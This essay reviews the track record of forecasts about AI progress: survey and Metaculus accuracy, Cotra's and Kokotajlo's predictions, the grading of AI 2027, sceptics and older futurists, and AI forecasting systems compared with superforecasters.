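The survey's respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they still underestimated its revenue. Metaculus users had made different mistakes a few years earlier. Prieto found that users in the site's AI tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error. The pooled results for all questions showed no sign of bias because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

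Prieto attributes the largest errors about computing power to a temporary rise in chip prices caused by the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining. Prieto was about 80% confident that the benchmark error was real, and expected forecasters to have learned from it. The AI Digest results fit that expectation, since the group's forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly right on two. But these were different people, and many forecasters may not have learned from the error. Soon afterwards, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel again gave forecasts that were too low on hard programming problems.

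About 70% of the tournament forecasts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than an even spread over all the possible answers would have. This is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecaster of the total of two dice would beat an even spread only two-thirds of the time, as Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus pointed out. The perfect forecast gives each total from 5 to 9 more than an even share of the probability, and those totals come up in 24 of the 36 possible throws.

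Metaculus' review of its AI record covered 64 yes-or-no questions, on which the users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and 88 questions about quantities. Metaculus scored each quantity question as a long series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a benchmark score would be below 40%, below 41% and so on, and averaged the Brier scores. The combined forecast scored 0.096 on these, which is 44% better than the 0.172 for an even spread of probability. On the ordinary yes-or-no questions, it was only 17% better than always saying 50%. But an even spread is a weak baseline, because hardly anyone thinks that every value in a wide range is equally likely.

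### Which traits predicted accuracy

AI Digest asked people when they expected human-level AI, so Epoch AI could test whether that belief predicted their accuracy on the five benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Scores on the public leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

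The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but the test was big enough to rule out a large one. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.24 for the later group's advantage. If the comparison included all 413 people on the leaderboard, split evenly between the groups, a random member of the later group would beat a random member of the earlier one only about 52% of the time.

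Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were not noticeably more or less accurate overall. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil.

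People who expected human-level AI later than the group's median date of 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as the others, so accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't favour 2030 over later dates. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, noted that the group's roughly accurate benchmark forecasts "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for 2030. Few real sceptics took part, and 90% of the group expected human-level AI by 2040, so the test mostly compared people whose dates were a few years apart.

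AI Digest also asked how many years people had worked in AI and how likely they thought a very bad outcome was. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues published forecasts broken down by these answers, and said the data would eventually show which groups were most accurate. The published results compare accuracy only between groups with different timelines, so nobody has yet shown whether experience in AI made forecasts in this survey more or less accurate.

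The background questions did not cover people's forecasting records. Some people already known for forecasting did well, including Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th. Three members of the AI Futures Project who let Lifland publish their names also did well, coming 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. These results are encouraging, but well-known forecasters who did badly are less likely to be mentioned. The Project also helped run the survey. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method.

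Metaculus provides a little more evidence on past accuracy. One of its combined forecasts gives more weight to users with better records and then makes the result more extreme. On yes-or-no questions about AI, it scored 0.182, better than the ordinary median's 0.207, but on questions about quantities it scored 0.103, slightly worse than the median's 0.096. Because the forecast uses both adjustments, these scores don't show the effect of weighting by past accuracy alone.

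Nobody has published a test of whether people who explained their forecasts were more accurate. On RE-Bench, people who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their number "a naive guess". Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that contains the outcome, relied more on past rates of improvement. Some of the highest forecasts were impossible, since the survey's background notes implied a maximum average of about 1.8. These impressions come from a few comments, but they fit the finding from the geopolitical tournaments that accurate forecasters start from what has usually happened.

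The leaderboard does contain one strong hint that people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 had an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall and eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, so only eight of the top 41 came from that earlier group. Based on the group's share of the leaderboard, we would expect about 14, and chance would produce so few less than 5% of the time. As in the geopolitical tournaments, part of what looks like better judgement may be newer information.

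### How often the ranges contained the answer

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the outcome. On each question, between 35% and 39% of those who answered gave a valid range.

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
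| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across all seven questions, 77.5% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that people had claimed. The OSWorld figure appears to be based on the earlier outcome of 66.3%, so it may be slightly inaccurate.

The 906 successes and failures are not independent, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome. A surprise such as the growth in revenue falls outside many people's ranges at once. Even in a perfectly calibrated group, the share of ranges that contained the outcome would be well below 80% on some questions and well above it on others. With only seven questions, the results are consistent with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence. They also describe only the minority who chose to give a range, who may have been more careful than the rest.

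Carlini's quiz, which asked for 90% ranges on what AI would be like in 2027 and 2030, suggested much worse calibration. Its questions covered topics such as laundry robots, the value of AI companies and the chance of a catastrophe. Respondents' ranges overlapped so little that Carlini could tell people were overconfident before any answer was known.

On Carlini's programming-contest question, at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the outcome. This limit comes from counting how many people's ranges contain each possible outcome and taking the highest count. For example, if three people forecast a test score and give ranges of 60–70%, 75–85% and 90–99%, no score falls inside more than one range, so at most one of the three can be right.

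This makes Carlini's evidence of overconfidence stronger in one way than the 57.7% for revenue. Bad luck could explain the revenue result, because the outcome might have been one of the rare ones that even sensible ranges miss. On Carlini's question, respondents would have looked overconfident whatever the outcome. The test can't rule out overconfidence, though, because if everyone gives nearly the same range, the best possible count is high even if they are all wrong.

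The two groups also faced different tasks. AI Digest's respondents looked about a year ahead and could see the latest known scores, while Carlini's looked at least two years ahead. AI Digest also let people skip the range, and those who didn't know how wide to make it probably skipped it.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026. Lifland said it covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and the boost people get from using AI. The questions resolve at the end of December, but some of the evidence is already available.

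Revenue has again grown extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. From the end of March it took about four months to double, and another doubling at that pace would bring it to about $210 billion by the end of December. The total depends partly on accounting, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share. The total therefore rises faster if Anthropic gains customers from OpenAI.

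Another question asks how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling. The answer comes from a line fitted to all record-setting models of the previous 12 months, so a single lucky result affects it less than it would affect a question about the longest horizon. Early in the year, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance to a doubling time of less than four months.

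Any change to METR's set of tasks complicates this question. The question's rules allow an updated set only if it is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are about as hard as before. Lifland makes the final decision.

Traders were more confident about public opinion. In Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which depends on a YouGov poll, they gave an 86% chance that more Americans would say AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits than the reverse. YouGov's poll asks people directly what they think of AI, while Gallup's asks them to name the country's most important problem. Someone who dislikes AI but worries more about the cost of living would express that dislike in YouGov's poll but not in Gallup's.

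## The records of individual AI predictors

Most people get their forecasts about AI from individuals, such as a blogger who predicted the last surprise or someone whose essay seems to be coming true. These people are usually known because of their successes, so those successes alone are a poor guide to how accurate they are overall.

Suppose 1,000 commentators each make five predictions that have an even chance of coming true, and all of them are guessing. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 will have perfect records. Anyone who looks for people who were right will find these 31 and won't be able to tell from their records that they were guessing.

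Now suppose that 100 of the commentators are skilled and get such predictions right 70% of the time. About 17 of them will get all five right, along with 28 of the 900 who guess. Most of these 45 people will still be lucky guessers, so the group will get only about 57% of its next predictions right. Longer records make skill much easier to identify. If everyone made ten predictions, about three skilled people and one guesser would have perfect records.

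A fair review of a predictor has to count every prediction, including forgotten ones. Someone other than the predictor should decide which ones came true, because predictors can interpret their own vague predictions generously. Hard predictions should also earn more credit than easy ones. Published reviews of AI predictors rarely meet all three conditions.

### Three trends for the same forecast

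Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third in the AI Digest survey, publishes numerical forecasts and later reviews them, though she does the scoring herself. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that in 2025 she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She then gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

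Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at just under five hours. If a horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every d days, it will be 5 × 2^(t/d) hours after t days. The forecast then depends mostly on which past period the forecaster uses to estimate d.

| Period whose rate continues | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from 1 January | End of 2026, counting from Opus 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
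| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra worked out the January figures in March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). While writing it, she realised she should have counted from the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November, which raises every projection. Her original forecast used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. Her median was therefore close to the slowest of the three trends.

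A longer period includes more models, so a few lucky results matter less, but it gives the wrong answer if the rate has really changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It still predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. So a forecaster could accept the recent rate and still expect less than 54 hours. Giving the slowest and fastest rates equal weight gives about 30 hours, not far from Cotra's 24.

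Cotra changed her mind within weeks. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to 12. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. The model usually got six attempts at each, and it solved 14 at least once and four every time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, even if METR could no longer measure it.

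That is roughly where the 2025 growth rate would lead from a starting point of 12 hours in early February. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the available tasks were too hard for it. The same calculation gives about 45 hours when started from the bottom of that interval and about 550 when started from the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

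In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could finish tasks that take a person roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's latest results came out on 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length was doubling every 3.6 months, still growing about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

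If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has already reached the top of Cotra's January range. Another six weeks at the same rate would take it to about 52 hours. Her January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and a forecast of 100 hours would be too high by a factor of 1.9. She would have been right to raise her forecast in March, but measured in doublings, she would have raised it nearly twice as far as she should have. A much stronger model could still appear in December.

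The 40-hour figure is also less certain than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times are all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

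How hard it is to multiply the horizon by a given amount also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the fast growth of 2025, because models had already made most of the easier gains by then. By Lee's figures, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024.

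### Ten tasks without a trend line

In January Cotra also picked two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each area by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
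|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable visual novel that lasts two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
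| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film over ten minutes long that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Organising | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Cotra most clearly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in the preceding months. Some people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write a publishable paper, but she thought her forecast had been "beaten in spirit". AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in the autumn, which supports her view of its mathematical ability but doesn't show that it can write such a paper.

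The results on games were mixed. Claude Fable finished one Pokémon game in about 50 hours, close to the time Cotra would expect a ten-year-old to take. In Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs on the lowest difficulty and none of 21 on a slightly higher one.

AI was furthest behind on the wedding, where Cotra thinks poor reliability and judgement would cause real trouble. The birthday party might already be possible, but it would take more setup and computing than anyone would want to use for a child's party.

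Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but her probabilities may still turn out to be about right. If the paper counts and the four-minute film is the only further success by December, AI will have done four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, as many as she predicted. Her Brier score would be 0.16, which is the average for a perfectly calibrated person who gives those odds. Ten forecasts are too few to establish calibration, especially since the two film tasks are nearly the same.

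She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes makes them easier for AI. These tasks are therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will manage vaguer work, such as choosing what to research.

Her revenue forecast will probably be too low for a second year. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion a year in December, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. In August, You and Bye's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was already $105 billion.

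### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay predicting how AI would develop in each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

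Kokotajlo expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, when training a leading model would cost over $100 million and revenue would cover the cost. He predicted a struggle between the United States and China over computer chips, but he expected it in 2024, and it began in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering. The models would work together in what he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's teams of AI agents. He predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

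He was wrong about several other things. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He thought developers would build agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about propaganda. He expected AI to make persuasion and censorship so effective that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology by 2026. He accepted that he was probably wrong, but added that AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared without anyone outside the companies noticing. That might be true, but it makes this part of the prediction very hard to refute.

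Only Kokotajlo and Collier did this grading. They picked out striking passages instead of counting every claim, and Kokotajlo said that some of his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge. He had also attached no probabilities to them. If the essay had turned out badly, people might never have looked at it again. Still, it is better evidence of skill than five lucky guesses, because he described several developments in the right order and nearly in the right years, though he says he was partly lucky with the years.

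Collier asked him how much this success should make her trust AI 2027, a later scenario he co-wrote in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. AI 2027 covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but more changes in technology. The four he named were large organisations of AI agents, AI that keeps learning as it works, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion. If each had an 80% chance of happening on schedule once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 41%. At 60% each, it would be 13%.

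### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 early in 2026. It found that the scenario's quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but admitted that at least one was already true before publication. It had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in the review it put the lead at two months or less.

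The group averaged its results by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 numerical predictions, would not dominate. Averaging the predictions one by one would have given a better result of 75%, with a median of 84%. Choosing the less flattering figure makes the group's self-assessment more believable, as does publishing the full list of predictions and outcomes.

Outsiders had started checking the AI 2027 scenario months earlier. In August 2025, commenters on a thread by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noticed that the scenario's graph showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. They also noticed that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month.

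The commenters were right that AI had fallen behind the scenario's schedule. The best SWE-Bench Verified score was only 80.9% in December, and The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The following May, METR measured an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. AI 2027 had allowed nine months for a rise that was still incomplete after 13, so progress was less than 70% as fast as predicted. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but it fits the group's own estimate.

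By November 2026 people were reaching opposite conclusions about the AI 2027 scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the scenario had overestimated, by more than 100 times, the length of the tasks AI could do in real research. In the companies' internal data, AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

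Research speed and task length can diverge, so both could be right. But Naam's comparison is somewhat unfair, because AI 2027 used METR's kind of task and had warned that real work might differ, as Naam acknowledges. Familiarity with the code could account for a factor of ten, which leaves another factor of ten unexplained.

Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implied. But OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March.

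### Checking the sceptics

Sceptics about AI have also made predictions with specific dates, but fewer. Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, assesses 12 claims about what would happen by or during 2025. The table includes five of them.

| Predictor | Claim about 2025 | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | No single system would solve more than four tasks from a list by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage | Correct |
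| Elon Musk | AI would probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Jessica Taylor | AI would probably still fail at some word puzzle, similar to a given one, that was easy for people | False |

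Marcus made the only prediction that Taylor judged fully correct. Another was partly correct. The other ten were wrong, and all of those except Taylor's own overestimated AI. But this was a convenience sample, and as Taylor points out, people who make notable predictions about the next year tend to expect something impressive.

Marcus had also made an easier kind of prediction. He bet that AI would not make a large jump within months, and always predicting no change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. He deserves credit for naming a date and a number, but he gave no probability, and we don't know how many other people would have agreed with him.

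Some of the verdicts depend on the measure. Taylor rejected line counts as a way to judge Amodei's claim about code, but someone who used them might reach a different verdict.

A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how close a prediction came. McLau's 60% forecast has a squared error of 0.36, even though AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than a year after the deadline. The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had given even odds of something similar by about 2050. McLau's mistake would have done much less harm than theirs to anyone planning ten years ahead.

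The sceptics' other claims are harder to score. Marcus predicted that in 2026 domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", but didn't say how many robots would count as very little. On whether an AI bubble would burst in 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet replied that what can't go on forever eventually stops. Nothing that happens in 2026 could disprove that. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, says that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is still decades away or longer. Although a breakthrough next year could disprove this, no one can confirm it for decades.

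Some of the optimists took much bigger risks. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of AGI not arriving by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, his forecast will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objected more generally that time horizons show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. Witkin argued that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Longer horizons can't refute this, because Witkin doubts the measure itself. Evidence from real work can test the objection, and the results from OpenAI support part of it. AI does much worse on real research than on METR's tasks, but it has been improving at both.

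### Whether early worry about AI earns trust

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He was dismayed that so many people there were talking about dangers from AI, and he wrote a critical article. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls this an obvious mistake and says he now trusts the people who worried about AI early on "much, much more".

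Matthews first points out that the people he met had little evidence to go on. OpenAI did not yet exist, and researchers had not invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The people he met still took seriously the idea that AI would improve quickly and transform society, and some built their careers on it. Matthews had expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to warn of any real danger, and he now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed.

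Matthews adds that some members of this community also forecast well over shorter periods. Cotra and Peter Wildeford did well in the survey of forecasts for 2025. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says the actual total is on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

Most of the people Matthews names succeeded. Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, became a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shaped Claude's personality. But Musk was on the main panel, and his forecast for 2025 failed. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. A fair test would check the predictions of everyone at the conference.

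Kokotajlo replies that the over-optimists were far outnumbered by people who dismissed AGI as science fiction. He cites DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who in the 2000s expected AGI in the late 2020s. This reply is reasonable for the past decade as a whole, but over single years, Taylor's review contains far more mistakes by optimists than by sceptics. The optimists may have been right about the direction of progress even though they were often wrong about how much would happen in the next year.

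Many of the early worriers also assumed that more computing power would keep making AI better. That assumption turned out to be right, which made them all look right at once, so their successes are not independent evidence.

Forecasters who rely on the same model can also share its errors. According to Scott Alexander, an older, influential model by Cotra was close on spending and the cost of computing, but it assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. People in the field also influence each other's numbers. When Cotra published her forecasts for 2026, people she respected told her that the forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

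A good short-term record is also little help in judging the most alarming predictions. A person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who expects it to bring great prosperity could both have predicted $520 billion of investment, so the outcome isn't evidence for one view over the other. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk.

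Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about the forecast that AI could make the economy grow by more than 10% a year. Kokotajlo said that growth used to be far slower than it is today, so it could speed up again, and that rabbits and grass show that things can multiply in weeks. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an Industrial Revolution. They chose different past cases for comparison, and no number of correct benchmark forecasts would show which choice is better.

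Matthews's position is more modest than his title suggests. He still thinks 30% annual growth is unlikely, but he now responds to such forecasts with "extreme skepticism", whereas he once would have dismissed them outright. His experience is a good reason not to reject an idea just because respectable institutions ignore it, but it is little evidence for any particular AGI date.

### Two verdicts on older futurists

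Forecasts about the distant future take decades to check, so some writers have looked at how earlier futurists did. Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures, and checked predictions old enough to judge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked the predictions that one admiring article had cited for this figure and found that 7% were right. By his count, the business writer Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

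For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, though Caplan mostly took the cautious side of other people's rash bets. Microsoft's early leaders were too vague about dates for Luu to score, but he thought they had been uncannily good at judging which technologies would matter.

According to Luu, the accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. The others tended to apply a few big ideas to everything, knew each subject only superficially, and did not seriously examine their past errors. This resembles Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs.

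Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy shows what Luu means. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that the rate would exceed a year annually within a decade. The actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil also expected computers to improve ever faster, although chip engineers already knew that important sources of their progress were running out.

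The low scores are better established than the explanation for them. Luu admits that choosing the accurate group from memory could have biased the comparison. He may have remembered knowledgeable people who were right and forgotten equally knowledgeable people who were wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict by studying a different group. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because of their accuracy. The research group Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions with help from contractors. Of the predictions about events at least 30 years away, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

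Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. Karnofsky thought that many of Asimov's correct predictions had been far from obvious, but that Heinlein's were less impressive. For example, Heinlein predicted that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' overall record was "fine", or at worst mediocre.

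He did not do the scoring himself, and Arb offered $5 for every correction it accepted. But he was arguing at the time that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want long-range forecasting to look possible. He also said there was no clear standard for what counted as a fine record.

Differences in how hard the predictions were could alone explain much of the gap between Luu's percentages and Arb's. Suppose two people are equally skilled, and each gets 80% of easy predictions right and 5% of hard ones. If one makes 60 easy predictions and 40 hard ones, and the other makes 10 easy and 90 hard, the first will be right 50% of the time and the second 12.5%.

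Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about Kurzweil. Karnofsky, relying on other people's reviews, rates Kurzweil's record between mediocre and fine, because his predictions were too aggressive overall but included some notable successes. The rating depends largely on how far one forgives wrong dates. According to Luu, Kurzweil has postponed his predicted date for unlimited life expectancy by more than one year for every year that passes.

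Cotra and Kokotajlo also extrapolate trends, but they publish their mistakes and try to explain them, the habit Luu found missing in poor predictors. Doing so doesn't guarantee that their next forecast will be better. In January 2026 Cotra had just concluded that she had been too optimistic about benchmarks, but by March she thought her new forecast of the time horizon was much too low.

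## AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems caught up with leading human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Developers can vary how long a system reasons or how much it reads and measure the effect on its accuracy, which is much harder to do with people. Some people have started asking these systems about the future of AI, a subject that skilled human forecasters have often got wrong.

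### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a program that leads them through a research process. Cassi AI's system, one of the best, first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It then retrieves recent information and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

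Metaculus runs simpler systems, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each system gives a language model a news summary and a prompt of about 30 lines. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each system runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.

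In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system split the work between three smaller agents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen, a rival company's system, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three could have relied on the same past cases, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

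Many builders also correct the final probability with a formula fitted to the system's past results:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one. If a system's forecasts have been too close to 50%, b is greater than 1. For example, with a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' review of its own research, reports that this kind of correction improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Some builders also forbid forecasts very close to 0% or 100%, so that one misread question can't ruin a season's score.

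### Three comparisons with people

ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is the only public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, and about 15% of the time for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't prove that they are equal, and the institute said the results fitted parity better than they fitted an AI lead.

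The second comparison was the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won. The best AI in the spring Cup had come third. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

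A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. By July, only two of the spring's ten best humans were in the summer's top ten, and the Preseen system that came third in the spring was fortieth. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Stories about AI systems' winnings are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a bettor with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But if a million such bettors tried, up to 18 would succeed on average, and we would hear mainly about them.

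The third comparison is the most careful. Each season Metaculus asks ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, some of the same questions as the AI systems. It picks the ten AI systems that did best on other questions, then compares their combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast. To score a question, it divides the probability the AI team gave to the outcome that occurred by the probability the Pros gave to it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The last column below converts the average score into a percentage.

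| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% below the Pros' |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% below |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% below |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% below |

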